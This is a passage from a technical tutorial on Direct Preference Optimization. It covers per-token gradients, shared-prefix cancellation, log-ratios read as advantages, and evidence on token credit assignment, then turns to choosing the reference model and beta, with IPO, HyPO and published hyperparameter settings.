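$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_t^w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_t^l} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

The right-hand sides do not depend on $t$. DPO treats tokens equally in the sense that all tokens of a pair share the coefficient $\beta$ and the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, and only the sign differs between the two responses. In the last section's worked pair, a comma and a wrong date would both get the multiplier 0.045. The loss doesn't divide by the number of tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms.

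Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this the "isotropic scaling assumption" in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. They also point out that equal coefficients do not imply equal gradients.

### The gradient of a single token

At each position the network outputs a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The log probability of the token $y$ that the response contains is therefore $z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and its derivative is

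$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y] - p_v$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others. Raising $\log p_y$ thus pushes the token's own logit up at the rate $1 - p_y$ and every other logit down at a rate equal to that token's probability.

The rate is 0.01 for a token that the policy predicts with probability 0.99, and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. Multiplying these rates by the coefficient of 0.045 gives pushes of 0.00045 and 0.0405, so the push on the less probable token is 90 times as large. Suppose a name consists of three tokens, and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.99, because the first makes them obvious. About 98% of the push on the name then goes to its first token.

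For a rejected response, the signs are reversed. The gradient of a preferred token vanishes as its probability approaches 1. But as the probability of a rejected token approaches 0, its rate approaches 1, so only the gradient weight, which depends on the whole pair, can shrink its gradient. The reference probability also limits how much a preferred token can add to the margin. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.99, its log-ratio cannot exceed $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$. With a reference probability of 0.1, the limit is 2.30. A rejected token has no such limit because log-ratios have no lower bound, and lowering its probability from 0.99 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log-ratio difference.

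These rates apply to the logits. All positions share the parameters that produce the logits, so an update that changes the logits for one token also changes them for others.

### Tokens that both responses contain

Suppose the two responses agree on their first $k$ tokens. At each position $t \le k$, both the token $y_t$ and the context $(x, y_{<t})$ are the same in the two responses. The policy therefore gives the token the same probability in both sums, and so does the reference model. Hence $a_t^w = a_t^l$ for every value of $\theta$, and

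$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{T_w} a_t^w - \sum_{t=k+1}^{T_l} a_t^l\right]$$

Because the terms cancel whatever the parameters are, their gradients cancel as well. A pair that first differs at token 150 gives no direct training signal on the first 149. (With dropout switched on, the two copies of the opening pass through different random masks, and the cancellation is only approximate.)

The probability of the shared opening can still change, because gradients from later tokens update the same parameters. If ten opening tokens each drift to a log-ratio of −0.5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ both implicit rewards fall by 0.5, and the drift doesn't affect the loss.

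Words that appear in both responses cancel in the DPO loss only if they come before the first difference. For example, if the preferred response is "The war ended in 1945, when Germany surrendered" and the rejected response is the same sentence with 1943, the words before the year cancel. The words after the year remain in the loss because their probabilities depend on which year precedes them. DPO raises the probability of "Germany" after 1945 and lowers it after 1943.

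How far these pushes offset each other depends on how similar the two contexts look to the network. For the output layer, the gradient of a token's log probability is $(e_y - p)\,h^\top$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the token and zeros elsewhere, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $h$ is the hidden state, the network's internal representation of the context. Before the common multiplier, the shared word contributes

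$$(e_y - p^w)\,(h^w)^\top - (e_y - p^l)\,(h^l)^\top$$

which is zero if the hidden states and predictions are the same, and small if they are nearly the same. The inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the hidden states times that of the vectors $e_y - p$. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that the second factor always lies between −2 and 2.

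The treatment of shared tokens matters in practice for code, because a correct and an incorrect program from the same model often differ in only one expression or if-block. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) argues that DPO should not compute its loss on the shared code after the difference, because correct tokens then receive negative rewards. They do in the rejected program, but the same code has a positive coefficient in the preferred program, so the net effect is smaller than the negative rewards alone would suggest.

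### How one label spreads over the worked pair

The next update's effect on each token of the worked pair also depends on the policy's current probabilities. The table below uses assumed values for these. Its last column is 0.045 times $1 - p$, positive for tokens in the chosen response and negative for tokens in the rejected one.

| Token | Log-ratio | Score ($\beta$ × log-ratio) | Policy probability $p$ | Push on own logit |
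|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred 1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | 0.10 | +0.0405 |
| Preferred 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | +0.0005 |
| Preferred 3 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.60 | +0.0180 |
| Preferred 4 | +0.2 | +0.02 | 0.50 | +0.0225 |
| Rejected 1 | −1.2 | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.0405 |
| Rejected 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.0005 |
| Rejected 3 | +0.1 | +0.01 | 0.80 | −0.0090 |
| Rejected 4 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.30 | −0.0315 |

Suppose people rejected the second response only because of its fourth token. The label doesn't record this. The harmless first token has the same coefficient and gets a larger push, because the policy assigns it a lower probability. The tokens' current log-ratios don't affect how the loss distributes weight among them either. If all four rejected tokens had a log-ratio of −0.35, the margin, the loss and the gradient weight would be unchanged.

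DPO can single out the tokens responsible for an error only over many pairs. If a harmless phrase occurs equally often in preferred and rejected responses, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. An error that occurs in the rejected response 90% of the time gets an average multiplier of 0.045 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.036, assuming the gradient weight is always the same. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle* claims that DPO needs more data for code because the programs in a pair are so alike.

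### The log-ratio as an advantage

In the original derivation, a whole response is one choice with one reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss from a process in which every token is a choice. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$, which is appended to give $s_{t+1}$. The process ends at the end-of-response token. Each token can have a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the sum of these rewards.

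Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total, in future rewards less the KL penalty, that any policy can still obtain from state $s$. It is zero once the response has ended. Choosing a token in state $s_t$ is then the same problem as choosing a response to a prompt, with $r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$ in place of the reward and $V^*(s_t)$ in place of $\beta \log Z(x)$. The formula for the reward from the last section becomes

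$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, the amount by which choosing it improves on the value of the state. (The $Q^*$ in the paper's title is the function that gives the value of a token in a state, and the advantage is $Q^* - V^*$.) Summed over a response, every intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

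$$\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t} r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels in their difference, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the normalising terms at single positions do not cancel between two responses, because the contexts at those positions differ. The telescoping sum instead cancels these terms within each response.

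The three responses from the last section, with rewards 0, 2.20 and 0.69, illustrate the advantage. Suppose the first is "A c", the second is "A d" and the third is just "B", and each reward comes with the last token. The reference model gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3, and after A it gives c and d 1/2 each, so every response still has a probability of 1/3. With $\beta = 1$, the value of the state after A is log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9) = log 5 ≈ 1.61, and the value at the start is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

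| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.61 − 1.39 = 0.22 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 − 1.39 = −0.69 |
| c after A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 − 1.61 = −1.61 |
| d after A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 − 1.61 = 0.59 |

The log of the ratio of each token's optimal probability to its reference probability equals the token's advantage, and these logs sum to −1.39, 0.81 and −0.69 for the three responses, as before. Token A has no reward of its own, but its advantage is positive because the best response is still possible after it. A token score from DPO should therefore reflect how the token changes the response's prospects, which is not always the same as whether the token is correct.

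Rafailov and colleagues also proved that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward, up to an added term $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ on each token, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state. These terms telescope too, so they move credit between tokens without changing any preference. In the example, a reward of 2.20 on d alone fits the second response as well as a reward of 1.61 on A and 0.59 on d.

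### Whether one label can identify the right token

The main objection to reading DPO's token scores as credit is based on this freedom. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on full responses can give partial responses any values. In the paper's extreme case, the score stays at zero until the last token and then jumps to the full reward. Such a model ranks complete responses perfectly but doesn't help choose any token before the last. *T-REG* (2024) raises a similar objection to DPO itself, arguing that its token rewards come from redistributing a reward for the whole response and often lack direct guidance.

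The theorem covers reward models whose scores for partial responses can vary freely. A language model is more constrained, because its next-token probabilities must add up to 1 in every state. In the three-response example, suppose the policy leaves A and B at their reference probabilities and changes only c and d, to 0.1 and 0.9. It then predicts the preference between the first two responses correctly. But its log-ratio is 0 for the third response and −1.61 for the first, so it predicts that people prefer the third to the first 83% of the time, while the true figure is 67%. A dataset with enough comparisons between all three responses would reveal the mistake and determine every token's log-ratio.

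If the only pair is "A c" and "A d", token A cancels out of the loss and nothing determines its score. Real preference datasets are much closer to this case than to complete data, since they contain only a handful of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt. The objection therefore holds for any dataset a developer is likely to have, though not for the exact optimum with complete data. With a realistic dataset, the scores depend on how the network generalises from other prompts, and experiments are needed to check whether the right tokens receive them.

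### Evidence on where the credit goes

Rafailov and colleagues examined the per-token scores of Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data. In one post, someone had asked for a salary between 38k and 45k and received an offer of 38k for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. The trained model's scores changed at both errors and stayed about the same on the other tokens, even those between the two errors. Two more examples, with a made-up "busted knee" and an "iPhone", gave the same result.

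The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative. It has no control in which an equally surprising but correct phrase replaces the error, so the scores might partly reflect surprise. Their second experiment is more indirect. If log-ratios are advantages, searching for a more probable response should also find a better one. Using beam search to keep the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, improved win rates by 10–15% on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. The gain fits the theory, but beam search can also help models not trained with DPO.

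Other researchers found less convincing scores. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a school maths problem in which DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both answers and overlooked key amounts of money. In an example from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the rewards were nearly uniform, although several wrong tokens, including a "13", got lower ones. Both examples come from papers promoting a competing method, and single examples can be found to support either side.

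Some of the noise may come from reading the scores too early in training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the token scores through a DPO run and found that the set of tokens with the largest scores changed considerably between early and late checkpoints. The scores also fluctuated more at positions where the reference model was more uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between that uncertainty and the variance of the score over the second half of training. That variance includes learning as well as noise, and the softmax gradient should produce larger movements at uncertain positions anyway. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the odd scores Chen and colleagues observed reflect an early stage of training.

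Tests against marked errors are more informative. In the benchmark *ProcessBench* (2024), a model has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained four models with DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, then scored each step by the sum of its token log-ratios. For comparison, they trained a second version, IPVRM. Like the first, it uses log-ratios, and its only label is whether the final answer is correct, but it applies that label to the average log-ratio of every partial solution. They also used each version to pick the best of several complete solutions.

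| Base model | F1, DPO | F1, IPVRM | Accuracy of chosen solutions, DPO | Accuracy of chosen solutions, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 |

DPO did almost as well as IPVRM at choosing complete solutions but clearly worse at finding errors. This is what one would expect if a label for the whole response leaves the credit for its individual parts "weakly identified", as Gao and colleagues put it. The benchmark's solutions also have a different format from those in training, which may also have contributed to the low F1 scores. But IPVRM scored higher despite the same change of format, so format alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap was smallest, at 3.2 points, for the largest model.

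In a separate measurement, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports an average F1 of 43.2 for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO, close to the Qwen3-8B result. Scores ranged from 72.1 on the school problems of GSM8K to 26.7 on the competition problems of Omni-MATH. The evaluators chose the scoring rule and threshold that worked best on GSM8K, which favours the GSM8K score. Scoring without the reference model gave an average of 42.8, with lower results on GSM8K and higher ones on Omni-MATH.

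*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) makes the most optimistic claim, that a reward defined as a log-ratio learns to judge single steps without step labels. Its models outperformed the baselines on MATH, and additional training on labelled steps brought no improvement. But that experiment measured how well the models choose among complete solutions, and a model can do this if its token rewards add up to the right total, even when they are assigned to the wrong tokens.

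Gao and colleagues also used the token scores as an extra reward in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Compared with rewarding only correct final answers, adding DPO's scores raised average accuracy from 33.5% to 34.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 4.2% to 4.5% for the 1B Llama model. It lowered accuracy from 14.5% to 14.0% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 9.8% to 8.8% for the 3B Llama model. Adding IPVRM's scores instead raised accuracy for all four models, though by only 0.1 points for the 3B Llama model.

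## Choosing the reference model and the penalty strength

Before training with DPO, someone has to choose the reference model and β. Both enter the loss through the margin. Define a model's *gap* on a pair as its log probability for the preferred response minus its log probability for the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's gap and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's. The margin is then $m = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is the same quantity as before, with the four log probabilities grouped by model instead of by response.

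### What the reference term does

For each pair, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a constant. Subtracting it sets every pair's starting margin to 0 if the reference model is the starting checkpoint.

Without the reference term, the starting margin would be $\beta\Delta_\theta$, which depends heavily on length. Suppose the preferred response is 85 tokens longer than the rejected one, and $\Delta_\theta$ is about −30 as a result. With β = 0.1, the margin would start at −3 and the weight at 0.95. If the rejected response were longer by the same amount, the margin would start at +3 and the weight at 0.05. The first pair would therefore get about 20 times the weight of the second before any training.

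The reference model's log-probability gap also determines how large the policy's gap must be before a pair's gradient weight becomes small. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 once the policy's gap is 22 above the reference model's. For a pair that starts at −30, this happens at −8, where the policy still gives the rejected response more probability, while a pair that starts at +30 has to reach +52.

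Because $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ depends on neither θ nor β, one can compute the reference log probabilities once, store them, and reuse them in every run on the same tokenised data. The reference model then takes up no memory during training.

### The original rule for choosing the reference model

The derivation assumes that the pairs are samples from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore use the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference whenever it is available. Public datasets often contain responses from other models. In that case, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference, as they did for the dialogue task.

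Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses brings it closer to the unknown source of the data but does little to make it rank the pairs correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several pretrained models this way and found no significant increase in the share of pairs where the preferred response was more probable. This is unsurprising, since the training never uses the rejected responses.

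Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first can also do harm. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes fine-tuning an already strong SFT model on reasoning traces from another model, Qwen3 32B, which made it worse. The same traces became useful when the developers paired them with worse responses for preference training. If a model is already better than the preferred responses, fine-tuning on them first would give DPO a weaker reference model and starting point.

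### How β changes the result

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Each SFT model was also its own reference model. The scores below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4's responses to the 804 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The last two columns come from held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

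| β | Mistral, win rate | Tulu 2, win rate | Mistral, pairs with a positive margin | Mistral, pairs with $\Delta_\theta > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate text | 76.6% | 70.4% |

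The common default of β = 0.1 was not the best value for either model, but the best values were close to ones that scored much worse. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered Mistral's score by almost 4 points, and Tulu 2 was already below its starting score at 0.01. With so few prompts, differences of about a point could be chance, but the drops at the lower end are larger.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the token probabilities. With a smaller β, more tokens had log probabilities far from the reference model's. For some tokens the average difference reached −10, which means their probability fell by a factor of about 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response token's probability fell the most, and outputs became longer. The loss depends only on the summed log-ratios, so it does not prevent such extreme changes in individual tokens.

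They also removed the reference model and used $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the reward. With the best β, 100, this reached a win rate of 12.84%, compared with 16.25% for DPO, and its responses were about twice as long as DPO's. When β is this large, a log-probability gap of only 0.1 between the two responses gives a margin of 10 and a gradient weight near zero, so training nearly stops on a pair as soon as the preferred response is slightly more probable. This may partly substitute for the reference model. Other reference-free methods add their own regularisation. SimPO, for example, divides the log-probability by response length.

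### Using a stronger reference model

The reference model does not have to be the starting checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose own win rates were 20.55% and 34.40%.

| Reference model | Mistral, best win rate | Tulu 2, best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25% | 7.85% |
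| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37% | 11.17% |

Mistral had a lower win rate with the stronger of the two references than with its own SFT model as the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model must resemble the policy, since each policy did best with a reference from its own family. Only the Mistral result is large enough to be much evidence for this, because Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points could be chance.

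Changing the reference model also changes the optimal policy. With β = 10, the gradient weight falls to 0.1 once the policy's gap exceeds the reference model's by 0.22, so training does little more than bring the policy's gap up to the reference model's. Mistral still got most of its improvement with this β, scoring 18.74% compared with its best result of 20.25% at β = 1. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating the stronger reference model, and the trained policy never scored higher than that model. Starting training from the stronger model is also worth considering if it is the same size as the policy.

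Another option is to update the reference model during training, as the variant TR-DPO does. Each update moves the margins back towards zero, which restores the gradient weight, but it also means that DPO no longer measures distance from a fixed model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) found that TR-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings compared, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

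### Why β cannot limit a unanimous preference

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that β does not keep the policy close to the reference model when everyone prefers the same response.

Let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between their rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives

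$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $p$ = 0.8, the last factor is 4 for β = 1 and about a million for β = 0.1. But however large β is, the factor grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, and at $p$ = 1 the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of exactly zero.

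Preference labels are often unanimous even when people would disagree. Most datasets contain one label per pair, so the observed frequency is 1 even if only 80% of people would agree with that label. With three independent labelers, all three would still choose the preferred response 51% of the time. When a pair's labels are unanimous, β affects only how fast the gradient weight shrinks as the margin keeps growing. In practice, the policy stays near the reference model because training ends and because similar pairs with opposite labels push the same parameters in opposite directions.

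A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem in principle, since its optimal rewards are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching that optimum. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Their remedy starts from a more general objective. A policy generates $y$, a fixed distribution $\mu$ supplies a competing response $y'$, and training maximises

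$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi,\ y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. (The paper writes τ for β.) With $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and Bradley–Terry preferences, the optimum is that of RLHF and DPO. This function puts great value on near-certainty: raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, so the two improvements add 0.1 and 0.009. The first term can then never exceed 1, and the KL penalty keeps its force.

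As with DPO, the optimal policy leads to a loss on pairs. Let $h = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a pair in the order $(y_w, y_l)$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues fit $h$ to $1/\beta$ when the first response is the preferred one and to 0 when it is not. Each labelled pair counts in both orders, and reversing the order changes the sign of $h$, so its contribution is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + (-h - 0)^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

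The last term is constant. Dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\left(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for $h$ is 5, which raises the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by a factor of 148. If $h$ goes past 5, IPO's gradient changes sign and reduces it. At the same point, DPO has a gradient weight of 0.38 and keeps increasing $h$. A β tuned for DPO is therefore not necessarily right for IPO. *GAW-PO* (2026), which compares several preference losses, used 0.1 for both because the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. The original evidence for IPO comes from simple bandit examples, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed actions.

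IPO limits only the difference between two log-ratios, so its loss stays the same if both fall by 50. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to both IPO and DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) adds a three-response example, similar to Xu and colleagues' example for DPO, in which the policy can satisfy the IPO loss on two responses while moving probability to the third. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model then has no upper bound.

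The squared loss isn't the only way to obtain a finite target. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that soft labels do it too. If training treats each label as correct with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

which reaches its minimum at $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$. For ε = 0.1 this is a margin of 2.2, or a log-ratio difference of 22 with β = 0.1 and 4.4 with β = 0.5. So β again determines where training ends. The weakness is that a single ε treats obvious and doubtful pairs alike.

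### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Unanimous labels make DPO push the policy for too long. Yuan and colleagues describe the opposite problem, which they call *premature satisfaction*. It occurs on *pessimistic* pairs, where the reference model gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. On these pairs, the gradient weight starts to fall as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even though the policy may still be far from preferring $y_w$.

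Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability gap (chosen minus rejected) is −20. When training has raised the policy's gap to −5, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 20) = 1.5 and the gradient weight has fallen to σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18. The policy still favours the rejected response by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1.

Yuan and colleagues' variant, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\max\{0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$. Pairs with a positive reference gap keep the DPO loss, and pessimistic pairs lose the reference term. For the pair above, the weights are:

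| Policy's gap | Odds in the policy | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 485 million to 1 for $y_l$ | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 148 to 1 for $y_l$ | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0 | equal | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +22 | 3.6 billion to 1 for $y_w$ | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The starting margin of a pessimistic pair is no longer 0, so the average loss in the first step is above log 2 even when the setup is correct.

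A stronger reference model reduces the number of pessimistic pairs but doesn't eliminate them. On the UltraFeedback training data, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even under a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO. Length probably explains part of this figure, because Yuan and colleagues summed log probabilities and, as Chen and colleagues note, preferred responses are usually longer.

Whether DPO reduces its updates too early depends on the goal. Under the RLHF objective, with a reference gap of −20 and β = 0.1, the policy's gap should end above zero only if more than 88% of people prefer $y_w$. If 80% do, the optimal gap is −20 + 13.9 = −6.1, and the policy at −5 has already overshot it. Yuan and colleagues instead want the policy itself to rank the pair correctly, though they acknowledge that HyPO may amplify noise when the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

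The HyPO paper's cleanest test compared DPO and HyPO on the same Llama 3 8B SFT model, with identical settings and the SFT model as the reference. HyPO's responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, against 24.3% for DPO. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2%, comes from a version that also uses a stronger reference model and adds a constant to the required gap. On the Llama models, that version beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing the two additions reduced the lead by 4.2 points.

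The clean test is good evidence that HyPO helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by preventing premature satisfaction. The test used β = 0.01, at which a pair's weight drops to 0.18 only after the gap has grown by 150. A reference gap of −20 would hardly matter, because the DPO weight would still be 0.45 when the two responses became equally probable. So either many pairs have negative reference gaps in the hundreds, or HyPO helps for another reason, such as the extra weight it gives to pessimistic pairs from the start.

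### DPO's poor ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs with $\Delta_\theta \ge 0$ a model's *ranking accuracy*. DPO training code usually logs a different measure, reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. In the table of Liu and colleagues' results, the Mistral policy with β = 0.1 had a positive margin on 71.8% of held-out pairs but gave the preferred response more probability on only 49.5%.

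Chen and colleagues tested several public models trained with DPO or RLHF and found ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. For Zephyr 7B, a DPO model, ranking accuracy on one validation set was 42%, or 54% after dividing each log probability by the response's length. Using the proportions of labelers who preferred each response, they calculated that a perfectly optimised policy would reach a median accuracy of 99% over a range of β. Unanimous labels inflate this figure, because the optimal policy then favours the preferred response by near-infinite odds, however wrong the reference model is.

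Their explanation is that DPO's loss can become low without the ranking changing. If the reference gap is $-c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.127 for a gap of −20, and to 0.007 for a gap of −50. Chen and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on Anthropic's dialogue data to see how often this happens. In the run they describe in most detail, with Pythia 2.8B, the policy at the lowest validation loss correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the correct order.

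A developer can use this formula to find the difficult pairs before training, from the reference log probabilities alone. But ranking accuracy is not a good target, because it can rise while win rate falls. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.005 raised Mistral's ranking accuracy from 60.5% to 70.4% but lowered its win rate from 16.25% to 12.36%. Chen and colleagues found that the two measures rose together early in training, but win rate then fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

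### Published settings and the cost of tuning

Settings from published DPO experiments span two orders of magnitude in the learning rate and even more in β:

| Source | Data or task | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OLMo* (2024) | general instructions | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) | general instructions | 5 or 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Yuan and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 0.01 or 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶ |
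| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) | paraphrase detection | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *GAW-PO*, DPO baseline | comparison of losses | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Most of the spread in β probably comes from whether the implementation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. Yuan and colleagues tried β values of 2 and 10 for methods that do this, and 0.01 and 0.1 for the others. For responses of 200 tokens, β = 10 on the average log-ratio is equivalent to β = 0.05 on the sum. Copying a β of 5 from an averaged loss into the standard loss would reduce the gradient weight to 0.1 once the log-ratio difference reached 0.44, and the policy would barely move.

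The other training settings vary less. *GAW-PO* follows the schedule of the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model: one pass over the data, batches of 128 pairs, and a learning rate that rises over the first 10% of training and then falls linearly. Yuan and colleagues used the same number of passes, batch size and warm-up, but with a cosine decay. In 2024, the first OLMo model used three passes.

The effect of β depends on the task and the length of training. *3D-Properties* (2024) calls it DPO's most sensitive parameter, ahead of the learning rate. In the paraphrase study, where a response is just a label, changing β made a modest difference. *GroupDPO* (2026) varied β from 2 to 15 in a loss that compares groups of eight responses, starting from the Olmo 3 7B SFT model. With an added likelihood term, intermediate checkpoints averaged between 50.6% and 51.2% on maths problems at every β. By the final step,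 the averages ranged from 46.5% at β = 2 to 50.4% at β = 10, so a larger β mainly limited the decline from training too long. Without the likelihood term, the run at β = 2 fell from 38.2% at step 200 to 0% at the end.

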